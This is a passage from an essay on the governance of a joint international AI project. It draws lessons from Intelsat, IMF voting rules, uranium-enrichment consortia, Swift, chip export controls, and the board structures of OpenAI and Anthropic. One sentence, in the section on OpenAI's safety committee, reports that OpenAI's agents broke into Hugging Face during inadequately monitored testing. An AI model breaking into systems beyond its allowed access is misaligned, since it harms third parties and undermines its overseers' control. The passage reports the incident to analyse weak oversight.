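MacAskill and Hadshar call Intelsat a "proof of concept". They argue it shows that several states can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance, and that both the United States and its allies can do better by doing so than if the United States acts alone. They don't claim that an international AI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project.

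The history supports the claim for satellites, but it is less clear whether the United States would accept dilution again. It did so partly because it expected to lose its lead, and an AI lead might grow once the leader had automated its research. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence if it expects to become more dominant.

However, the partners would start from a stronger position than Europe had in 1964. The United States built its satellites without foreign technology, but its AI companies depend on chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chip-making machines from ASML in the Netherlands. MacAskill and Hadshar think this could win the allies better terms, though it might also slow the negotiations. They add that this leverage could disappear once the United States had its own chip industry or owned enough chips.

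The United States also gave up very little military power in 1973. Its armed forces had their own classified satellites, so the shared system mainly carried civilian telephone calls and television. A single AI model could both write software for a bank and plan an air campaign, so a government would be much more reluctant to share control of it. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes, or giving full access only to the founders. They also hope that AI could monitor whether anyone was using the shared models for military purposes. A small membership would make it easier to share secrets, but it would also leave fewer countries able to object.

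The biggest difference is what a member could gain by seizing the project. If the United States had taken over every Intelsat satellite, it would have owned a telephone network that other countries could refuse to connect to. A state that seized a shared AI model could run it without anyone's cooperation. It could also get the same benefit by copying the weights, whereas nobody could copy a satellite in orbit. So Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state might sign such a treaty, but much weaker evidence that it would keep to it once AGI existed.

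### The IMF's 85% rule

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, is more than eighty years old and has 191 members. Each member pays in a *quota*, a sum based roughly on its weight in the world economy, and gets most of its votes in proportion to it. According to the IMF's *Annual Report 2025 Appendices* (2025), the United States had 16.49% of the votes in April 2025, Japan 6.14% and China 6.08%.

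At the IMF, a simple majority is enough to approve loans and many other decisions, so the United States needs many allies to pass anything. But the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that major decisions need 70% or 85% of the vote, depending on the subject. The other members together hold 83.51%, so the United States has an effective veto over any decision that needs 85%. In the 1970s, as the American share fell towards 20%, the members agreed to raise the threshold for several important decisions from 80% to 85%, which preserved the veto.

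Other countries can also block these decisions, but only in groups. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands together have 16.04% of the votes, so they could do it if all five agreed, though that is much harder than one government using a 16% share alone.

Changes in quotas also need 85% of the vote, so the United States can stop the other members from taking away its veto. In 2010 the members agreed to shift some votes towards large emerging economies. The Congressional Research Service (2015) expected this to lower the American share only slightly, but Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015. The American share was 16.74% in April 2015, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2015), and the reform and later changes have since lowered it by a quarter of a percentage point.

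The same thing has happened again. The IMF (2023) announced in December 2023 that governors with 92.86% of the votes had backed a 50% increase in every member's quota. The American governor must have been among them, because the others do not hold that many votes. The increase also needed formal consent from members with 85% of the quotas. By the end of October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, which holds 17.43% of the quotas, had not consented, and without it the total cannot exceed 82.57%.

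Successive American treasury secretaries supported the increase, but Congress did not pass it. Lawder and Shalal (2026) reported in April that some Republicans thought the increase would help China, because the deal included a promise to revise the shares later. That month a committee of finance ministers asked for the remaining approvals "with no further delay" (IMF, 2026). Three weeks later the board extended the deadline by another six months, to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

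The delay has done limited harm, since the IMF can borrow from its members in the meantime. A similar rule in an AI consortium could be more damaging. Suppose a charter limits training runs to 10²⁷ operations, and better algorithms later make much smaller runs dangerous. If tightening the limit takes 85% of the votes and the largest member holds more than 15%, that member can keep the old limit by doing nothing, even if its president has agreed to the change. The consortium might not be able to wait five years for Congress, as the IMF's members did.

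The ministers also endorsed principles for future changes to the IMF's quotas, which should be "gradual" and avoid large shifts in any one review. This protects small members from sudden losses, but also the largest one. Intelsat's founders promised from the beginning to replace their first voting rules. The IMF, by contrast, must only review its quotas at least every five years, and they stay the same if a review fails to win enough votes.

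### Urenco and the stolen designs

Two uranium-enrichment companies had to worry about theft much more than Intelsat did. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium atoms that split easily. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can go into a bomb. Enrichment is usually done with fast-spinning *centrifuges*, which anyone with the designs, the materials and enough skill can build.

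Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, still operates more than fifty years later. It is owned in equal thirds, with German energy companies holding Germany's share, and a joint committee of the three governments must decide the most sensitive questions unanimously. No member has a position like that of the United States in Intelsat or the IMF. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* points out that the treaty between the three countries avoids the inequality between partners that arises when only one country's law governs their company.

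Equal control did not keep the technology inside the three countries. From 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. His employer asked him to help translate documents about advanced centrifuges, and he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with designs and a list of suppliers. He helped build Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

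The three governments' vetoes couldn't prevent this theft, because Khan didn't need their approval. The weak point was a subcontractor whose staff could read the documents. An AI consortium would have many such weak points, including cloud companies, chip suppliers and outside auditors. The consequences of a theft could also come faster, because someone who stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips, while Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn Khan's papers into working machines.

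Urenco's technology has since gone to plants in France and the United States under "black box" terms. A French company runs the plant in France, and a Urenco subsidiary runs the American one, but neither host country learns how the centrifuges work. Sealed AI chips are meant to allow the same kind of sharing. The centrifuge agreements show that governments will accept such terms from close allies, but they don't show that the seal would hold against a host determined to break it.

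### Eurodif and its Iranian shareholder

France organised a rival company, Eurodif, in 1973, with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran as partners. France would host the plant and keep the technology to itself, while the others would help pay for the plant and buy its fuel. This made theft less likely, because the partners did not help run the plant. It also left them without the information they needed to judge the company's decisions, as Arms Control Today notes.

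Iran lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974, which entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the plant's output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government had little interest in nuclear power, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. The two countries argued over the money until the end of 1991, when they agreed that Iran should be repaid a total of $1.6 billion.

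By then Iran had changed its mind and was asking for its uranium. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had run out in 1990. The plant never supplied Iran any fuel, although Iran remained a shareholder. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later confirmed that, under the 1991 agreements, Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium.

The shares gave Iran little influence either. An old report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* gives France 28% of Eurodif, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The other 25% belonged to a holding company called Sofidif, which France owned 60% of and Iran 40%. France's own stake was therefore 43% (28% plus 60% of 25%), and Iran's was 10%. But if the majority owner decided how Sofidif voted, France controlled 53% of the votes in Eurodif, including those from Iran's 10%.

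Iran had cancelled first, so its treatment was not simply a breach of contract. Governments that feared an Iranian bomb would also see the outcome as a success for the design, because the host could refuse to supply a partner it no longer trusted. Iran came to use the experience as a standard argument for enriching uranium at home. It also had other motives, since it had begun buying centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987, four years before the settlement. Those designs had leaked from Urenco, another European consortium, and Iran used them to build its own enrichment programme.

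### Bargaining for more than votes

A small founding member of a joint AI project would probably start by bargaining over its share of the votes. Iran's experience suggests that the member should care at least as much about what the project must deliver and what happens if the host refuses. The charter could promise each member a fixed amount of computing time on the newest model. It could also place that capacity in sealed machines on the member's own territory, so that the host could not cut it off with an export order. The promise would still be worth little until the host had shipped the first machines.

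Limits on the largest member's votes would also do little if that member could work outside the project. The 40% cap did not stop the United States from licensing competitors to Intelsat. MacAskill's limit on members' own training runs is therefore as important to the small partners as any veto, though they would still need a way to detect and respond to secret runs.

How long the project has to last depends on its purpose. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. MacAskill's project might need only a short monopoly, so it would not have to be as durable as the IMF. But Intelsat's partners waited more than eight years for fair voting rules, and in that time the United States made the technical choices it cared about most. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that an AI project also start with an interim agreement, as Intelsat did, because it would be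 quicker to negotiate. If AGI arrived during the interim period, the United States would have its majority when control mattered most, and its partners might have no leverage left to negotiate a permanent agreement.

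## Whether control of a supply line stays collective

Iran owned shares in Eurodif but could not make France deliver any uranium, because France hosted and controlled the plant. One state can still gain influence over a supply line that has thousands of owners or essential companies in several countries, though such a line looks harder to take over. Swift, the banks' messaging network, has thousands of owners, but the United States secretly got data from it for years and later had Iranian banks cut off from it against the EU's wishes. AI chips depend on companies in at least five countries, and American rules already apply to most of them.

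### How hubs give states power

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate into a few hubs. New users join the largest hub because it connects them to the most people. Leaving is hard because a rival network is of little use until many others move too. The companies that build these hubs usually want efficiency or profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it for other purposes. Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

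Farrell and Newman describe two ways to do this. The state can collect the information that passes through the hub, which they call the *panopticon effect* after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub, or threaten to, which they call the *chokepoint effect*.

To use a hub against other countries, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as authority over the hub. The United States collected huge amounts of internet data from American companies but mostly didn't cut other countries off, because it had few legal tools for doing so and thought an open internet served its interests. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries may have to act together. If a market has no hub, as with oil, which has many sellers, nobody has this kind of power over it.

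### A network that banks own together

In the early 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own system for sending payment instructions. Its competitors didn't want to depend on that system, so European and American banks founded Swift, a cooperative, in 1973. They put its headquarters near Brussels to keep it out of the rivalry between New York and London. Swift doesn't hold money, but banks use its messages to arrange international payments, and by 2016 about 11,000 institutions depended on it.

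On paper, no state controls Swift. According to the company, about 2,400 shareholders elect its 25 directors, and the G-10 central banks oversee it, led by Belgium's. China's and Russia's central banks have belonged to a wider oversight forum since 2012.

An international body against money laundering asked for Swift's data in 1992, and Swift refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served it with subpoenas, which were harder to resist because Swift kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia. The Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) describes mass requests that named no individuals and included European transactions. Swift complied without telling its 7,800 client institutions. It told the central banks that oversaw it, but Belgium's central bank decided that the matter was outside its powers. Thousands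 of co-owners therefore learned of the arrangement only when the press revealed it in 2006. In *Submits comprehensive legal rebuttal to Belgian Privacy Commission*, Swift maintained that the subpoenas were mandatory and that it had acted lawfully.

Europe gained real influence over American access to Swift's data only when Swift changed where it stored the data. Swift decided that from January 2010 it would store messages between EU countries only in Europe. According to the European Parliament's *Accord UE/États-Unis* (2010), this would have ended American access to much of the data, so the United States had to negotiate. The Parliament rejected the first agreement by 378 votes to 196 (Hunton's *European Parliament rejects the SWIFT agreement*, 2010). This veto led to a revised agreement with better safeguards, which the Parliament approved that July, but it did not end American access.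 In Swift's *European Parliament adopts EU-US Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Agreement* (2010), the company's chief executive welcomed the safeguards, which included limiting requests to counterterrorism and auditing the justification for every search. Farrell and Newman think the dominant politicians in Europe quietly approved of the programme as long as the Americans shared what they found.

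### Cutting off Iran and Russia

In February 2012 a US Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on Swift if it kept serving Iranian banks. The next month the EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, banned messaging services for the banks on its sanctions list, and Swift disconnected them. Farrell and Newman think the EU would probably not have acted without American pressure, and that the United States might have struggled to act alone against united European opposition.

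The United States did act alone in 2018, after leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran. The EU still supported the agreement and tried to bar European companies from complying with the renewed American sanctions. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reports that the US government had told Swift it could face sanctions if it didn't comply. Swift suspended several Iranian banks on 5 November, the day the sanctions returned. In its explanation, quoted in AFP's *US sanctions* (2018), Swift cited the stability of the global financial system and did not mention American pressure.

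Swift says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions and follows EU law. But EU law did not require the 2018 suspension, which Swift calls an "isolated event". The Banque de France (2022) says Swift can suspend services to comply with the law, because a client has broken its contract, or for maintenance, security or resilience. Resilience is a broad enough reason to cover a suspension made in response to a threat from a powerful government.

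Belgium had legal authority over Swift, but the United States had a second source of leverage in the dollar. Most large international banks need access to dollars, so they could hardly risk a dispute with the United States over a few Iranian customers. France, Germany and Britain created a separate channel for trade with Iran in 2019. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023.

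The exclusion of Russian banks from Swift in 2022 was a joint decision. According to Swift (2022), the EU ordered it after consulting Britain, Canada and the United States, and Swift disconnected seven Russian banks on 12 March. Russia's central bank belonged to Swift's oversight forum, but the forum only shared information and gave the bank no veto.

| Decision | US position | EU position | Result |
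|---|---|---|---|
| Data, 2001–2006 | Demanded access | Not consulted | Secret access |
| Data, 2010 | Wanted to keep access | Wanted safeguards | Access with audits |
| Iran, 2012 | For cutting banks off | For, partly under US pressure | Banks cut off |
| Iran, 2018 | For cutting banks off | Against | Some banks cut off |
| Russia, 2022 | For cutting banks off | For | Banks cut off |

In practice, a bank could stay connected only if both Washington and Brussels allowed it. Europe could therefore use the shared hub to cut banks off, but couldn't reliably keep them connected.

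### The countries behind an AI chip

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading AI chips, using mainly American software. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. It prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Most of the fast memory beside the processor comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment.

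This is close to a 5-of-5 rule for making new chips, because production would slow badly or stop if any of the five countries refused to take part. But the rule works in only one direction, as it did at Swift. The Netherlands can refuse to sell a machine to China, but it can't make the other four countries supply China, so when allies disagree about a customer, the strictest tends to get its way.

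The United States also has some control over the other countries' parts of the supply chain. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, and almost every chip factory uses American tools. Under the *foreign direct product rule*, the US government claims the right to license certain goods made abroad with American technology. This lets it veto sales by non-American companies to non-American customers.

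### How much the allies could decide

The Dutch had the most say at the beginning. In 2018 they licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. American officials looked for a way to block the sale, but the machine contained too little American technology for US export rules to cover it at the time, so they had to press the Dutch government instead. The Dutch could have refused, but they let the licence lapse in 2019. No EUV machine has gone to a Chinese chipmaker.

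Taiwan had much less choice in 2020, when the United States required foreign factories to get a licence if they used American equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese technology company. Taiwan's government had no vote on the rule. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although Huawei had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before. In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop supplying some AI chips to Chinese customers, after a chip TSMC had made turned up in a Huawei processor.

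In October 2022 the United States announced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment without waiting for its allies. Japan and the Netherlands agreed a few months later to add their own, which took effect in July and September 2023. ASML's Chinese customers used the delay to rush to buy older machines that were still legal. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

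Washington then extended its rules to some of those older machines if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government took back formal control over licensing these machines by adopting much the same restriction. Three months later, new American rules on foreign-made equipment exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had similar controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

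The allies could delay restrictions and influence their details, and the Dutch had a veto as long as American law did not apply to the machine. After the United States changed its law, the allies mostly chose between restricting sales themselves and having the United States do it.

The allies also had no formal say when Washington loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for the US government receiving 25% of the revenue. Companies in allied countries had earlier given up sales to China at American request.

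### American rules in December 2026

H200 sales still need a licence. A January 2026 rule lets officials consider applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them, but it kept that presumption for Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. One official's priorities can therefore considerably affect how strict the policy is.

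Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced chips could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November, announcing that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five additional countries. Reports differ on when the rule takes effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) later cited the department as saying it took effect on 19 November.

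Congress may go further. In July, lawmakers moved to add three measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China much as it reviews arms sales, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December. The bills were still not law four days later, when *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to pass export controls without delay.

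### Finding smuggled chips

On the day Scott backed the bills, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before Scott's committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says he had not acknowledged the smuggling before. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

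Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is more than the 100,000 chips in one of the largest AI data centres of that year, though smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers. Criminal cases give firmer but much lower figures. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

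The Chip Security Act would allow chips' locations to be checked through inspections of data centres, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. To check a location by signal, a trusted computer sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the message took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler who delayed the reply would only make the chip look further away. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere closer.

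The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

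Location checks would show that a chip was in Malaysia, but not that a company in Shanghai was renting it. They would also let the US government learn where other countries keep their AI chips. If the chips needed an American licence to keep working, the government could also disable them after they were sold. FlexHEGs are meant to avoid this by giving several states a share of control over the rules built into the chips. Unless allies have such a share, better tracking would give more power to the United States, which is already the strongest state.

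### China builds its own supply line

The more often a state uses a chokepoint, the more reason others have to find a way around it. Farrell and Newman point out that a 2018 American ban on supplying the Chinese company ZTE seems to have made China's government reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables before the First World War similarly encouraged Germany to develop wireless communication.

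By 2023 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was mass-producing chips for Huawei's phones without EUV machines. It exposed each layer several times with older machines, a method that is slower and produces more faulty chips. By early 2025 a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, according to press reports that December. The prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

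Chinese companies still struggled to make enough chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese companies also lagged in making fast memory. The controls have therefore given the United States more time, but they have also created a captive market for Chinese chipmakers.

China has also found a chokepoint. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into magnets for cars, weapons and factory equipment. In 2025 it restricted exports of several of them, and some carmakers had to stop production. That autumn it suspended its newest restrictions for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended export controls to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies. So a country that controls an essential supply can win concessions from the United States, at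 least if it is willing to accept retaliation.

### What allies could do with their veto

The hopeful view is that each country in the chip supply chain can demand a share of control over AI. MacAskill's plan relies partly on this, since the supply-chain countries among its founding members could threaten to cut off supplies to the United States. Forethought adds that other democracies could buy as many chips as possible and say they would use them only in an international project. They would then keep that stock even under a later embargo.

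No ally has tried anything like this against the United States, but indirect evidence suggests that the threat would be difficult to carry out. Taiwan depends on American support against China, and ASML depends on American parts and customers. The US government could also limit the stockpiling. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped sales of AI chips to most countries, including some NATO members. MacAskill's eight partner countries were all exempt, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took full effect, but a later government could write a stricter one.

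The United States is also building substitutes. TSMC began making Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025 and has promised to invest $165 billion there, which weakens Taiwan's veto. The Dutch veto should last longer because no American company sells EUV machines. But an Arizona factory with machines already installed could run for some time after the Dutch stopped selling new ones, as long as it could get parts and repairs.

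An embargo would also take time to have much effect. Suppose a country's AI computing power doubles every year. If its suppliers stopped deliveries for a year, it would end up with half as much as it had planned. That would be a serious setback early in a race to build AGI, but it would do little to restrain a government that already had AGI and enough chips to run it.

The pessimistic view fits the record better, but the allies still have some leverage. Farrell and Newman think European allies are among the countries best placed to build alternatives, because they control important hubs or could credibly create their own. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, the United States would have to retaliate against four suppliers it needs. Even together, they would have the most leverage before the project had its chips, so they should use it then to get lasting rights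 in the charter.

One such right would be a promise by the United States not to use its export rules against members' companies unless a supermajority of members agrees. The exemption that Japan and the Netherlands received in December 2024 was a weaker version, because the United States granted it unilaterally and can withdraw it the same way.

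## Whether outsiders can hold a check on an AI company

Allies find it hard to restrain a state that controls chips they need. A company ought to be easier to restrain, since a court can enforce its charter against whoever runs it. Yet OpenAI's board had legal authority over the company's chief executive in 2023, and he was back in the job five days after it fired him.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit structure in 2015 because they thought it was the most trustworthy way to build AGI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The nonprofit later created a for-profit company to attract investors, and kept control of it. By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members, and any four could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors had no vote, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13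 billion, had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November four directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he resigned from the company that evening. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

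Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, interim chief executive, the second in three days. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday, the directors agreed to take Altman back. D'Angelo stayed on a new three-person board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, and the other three directors who had dismissed Altman left.

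Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the power to dismiss Altman. In Wu and colleagues' terms, though, the four directors were a minimal sufficient coalition only for the dismissal. Keeping OpenAI going without him also required the cooperation of the staff, who could leave, and of Microsoft, which supplied the computing power and already had rights to OpenAI's technology. Together, the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt most of the company outside the board's authority. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

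The directors weakened their position by not explaining their decision. Toner said the following year that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The staff did not have this account in November 2023 to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. A board that had published its reasons, prepared Microsoft and found a willing successor might have lasted longer.

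None of this settles whether Altman deserved to be removed. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the directors had acted within their discretion, but his conduct did not require his removal. He then rejoined the board. The old directors had won a few concessions, including the review, and Brockman did not regain his board seat. But in May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety research left, and one wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Axios reported.

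### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its profit-making arm into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under the plan, OpenAI's nonprofit would have given up control. Not For Private Gain's *AN OPEN LETTER* argued that this would betray OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It quoted Altman's 2017 explanation of why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

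The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had more power over the company than its own board did in 2023. They can go to court to protect a charity's assets, and the staff could not defeat them by moving to Microsoft. OpenAI was also short of time, because an investment of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

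It completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The attorneys general also obtained several conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' returns.
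- A safety committee of the Foundation can demand changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair does not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The main weakness was that almost the same people sat on both boards at first, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. Enforcement also depends on two state officials, whose successors may care less about it.

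A separate 2025 agreement with Microsoft created a panel of independent experts that must verify any declaration by OpenAI's board that the company has built AGI. The board could previously make that declaration alone, which would have cut Microsoft off from the new technology. But the panel's purpose was commercial. Its verdict would have ended some of OpenAI's payments and some of Microsoft's research rights, and it had no say in whether the AGI was safe or whom it obeyed. In April 2026 the companies renegotiated, and OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so much less money depends on how AGI is defined.

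The safety committee's powers are also limited because halting a release does little about a model that causes harm while the company is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that, months earlier, employees had warned managers that OpenAI was not monitoring new models adequately during tests. The managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

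### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, gave outsiders a role before any crisis forced it to. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company but holds a special share that lets it choose four of the seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health expert, who chairs the trust; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026).

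Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 added a second centre of power, the seven co-founders. Together they hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder questions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that selling more ordinary shares to the public does not dilute this majority. The founders can therefore normally choose the other three directors. If most of the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders.

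| Seats on Anthropic's board | Who chooses | Who can overrule the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The trust | Nobody |
| One "designated" seat | The trust | The employees, if a board committee asks them |
| Three | The founders | Nobody, unless the founders are split |

Whoever holds the designated seat could decide a serious dispute. Suppose the trust wanted to replace Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the founders' three directors objected. The trust would need all four of its own directors, but it can be sure of choosing only three. When it fills the designated seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve and put the question to a staff vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. In 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened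 to resign to protect their chief executive. If Anthropic's employees were as loyal, they could protect theirs in the staff vote.

An empty seat has a similar effect. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), the chief executive could break a tie before the flotation. For those months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, though the trustees could have restored it by appointing somebody.

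The trust works mostly through the directors it picks. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions, but Anthropic's prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The company must still warn them before certain actions, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. loops presumes this is meant to give the trust's directors time to object.

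When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The founders' special share may have made the override easier or harder to use, depending on whether its votes count toward the supermajority. If the override required 75% of all votes, including the founders' 50.1%, nobody could use it without the founders, who would need half of the other votes.

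KSL reports that the directors would still have to respect the company's public purpose if the trust's share passed to someone else or disappeared. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that purpose, so the people it is meant to benefit can't sue.

The trust has not yet faced a public confrontation like the one at OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the company's stock market listing to put growing pressure on the structure. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably have to ask its new investors for patience while it loses billions of dollars. Those investors have few votes that matter. Microsoft had no such votes at OpenAI, but it got its way because OpenAI depended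 on it. Anthropic's largest suppliers of computing power could apply the same pressure.

### The pledge at the White House

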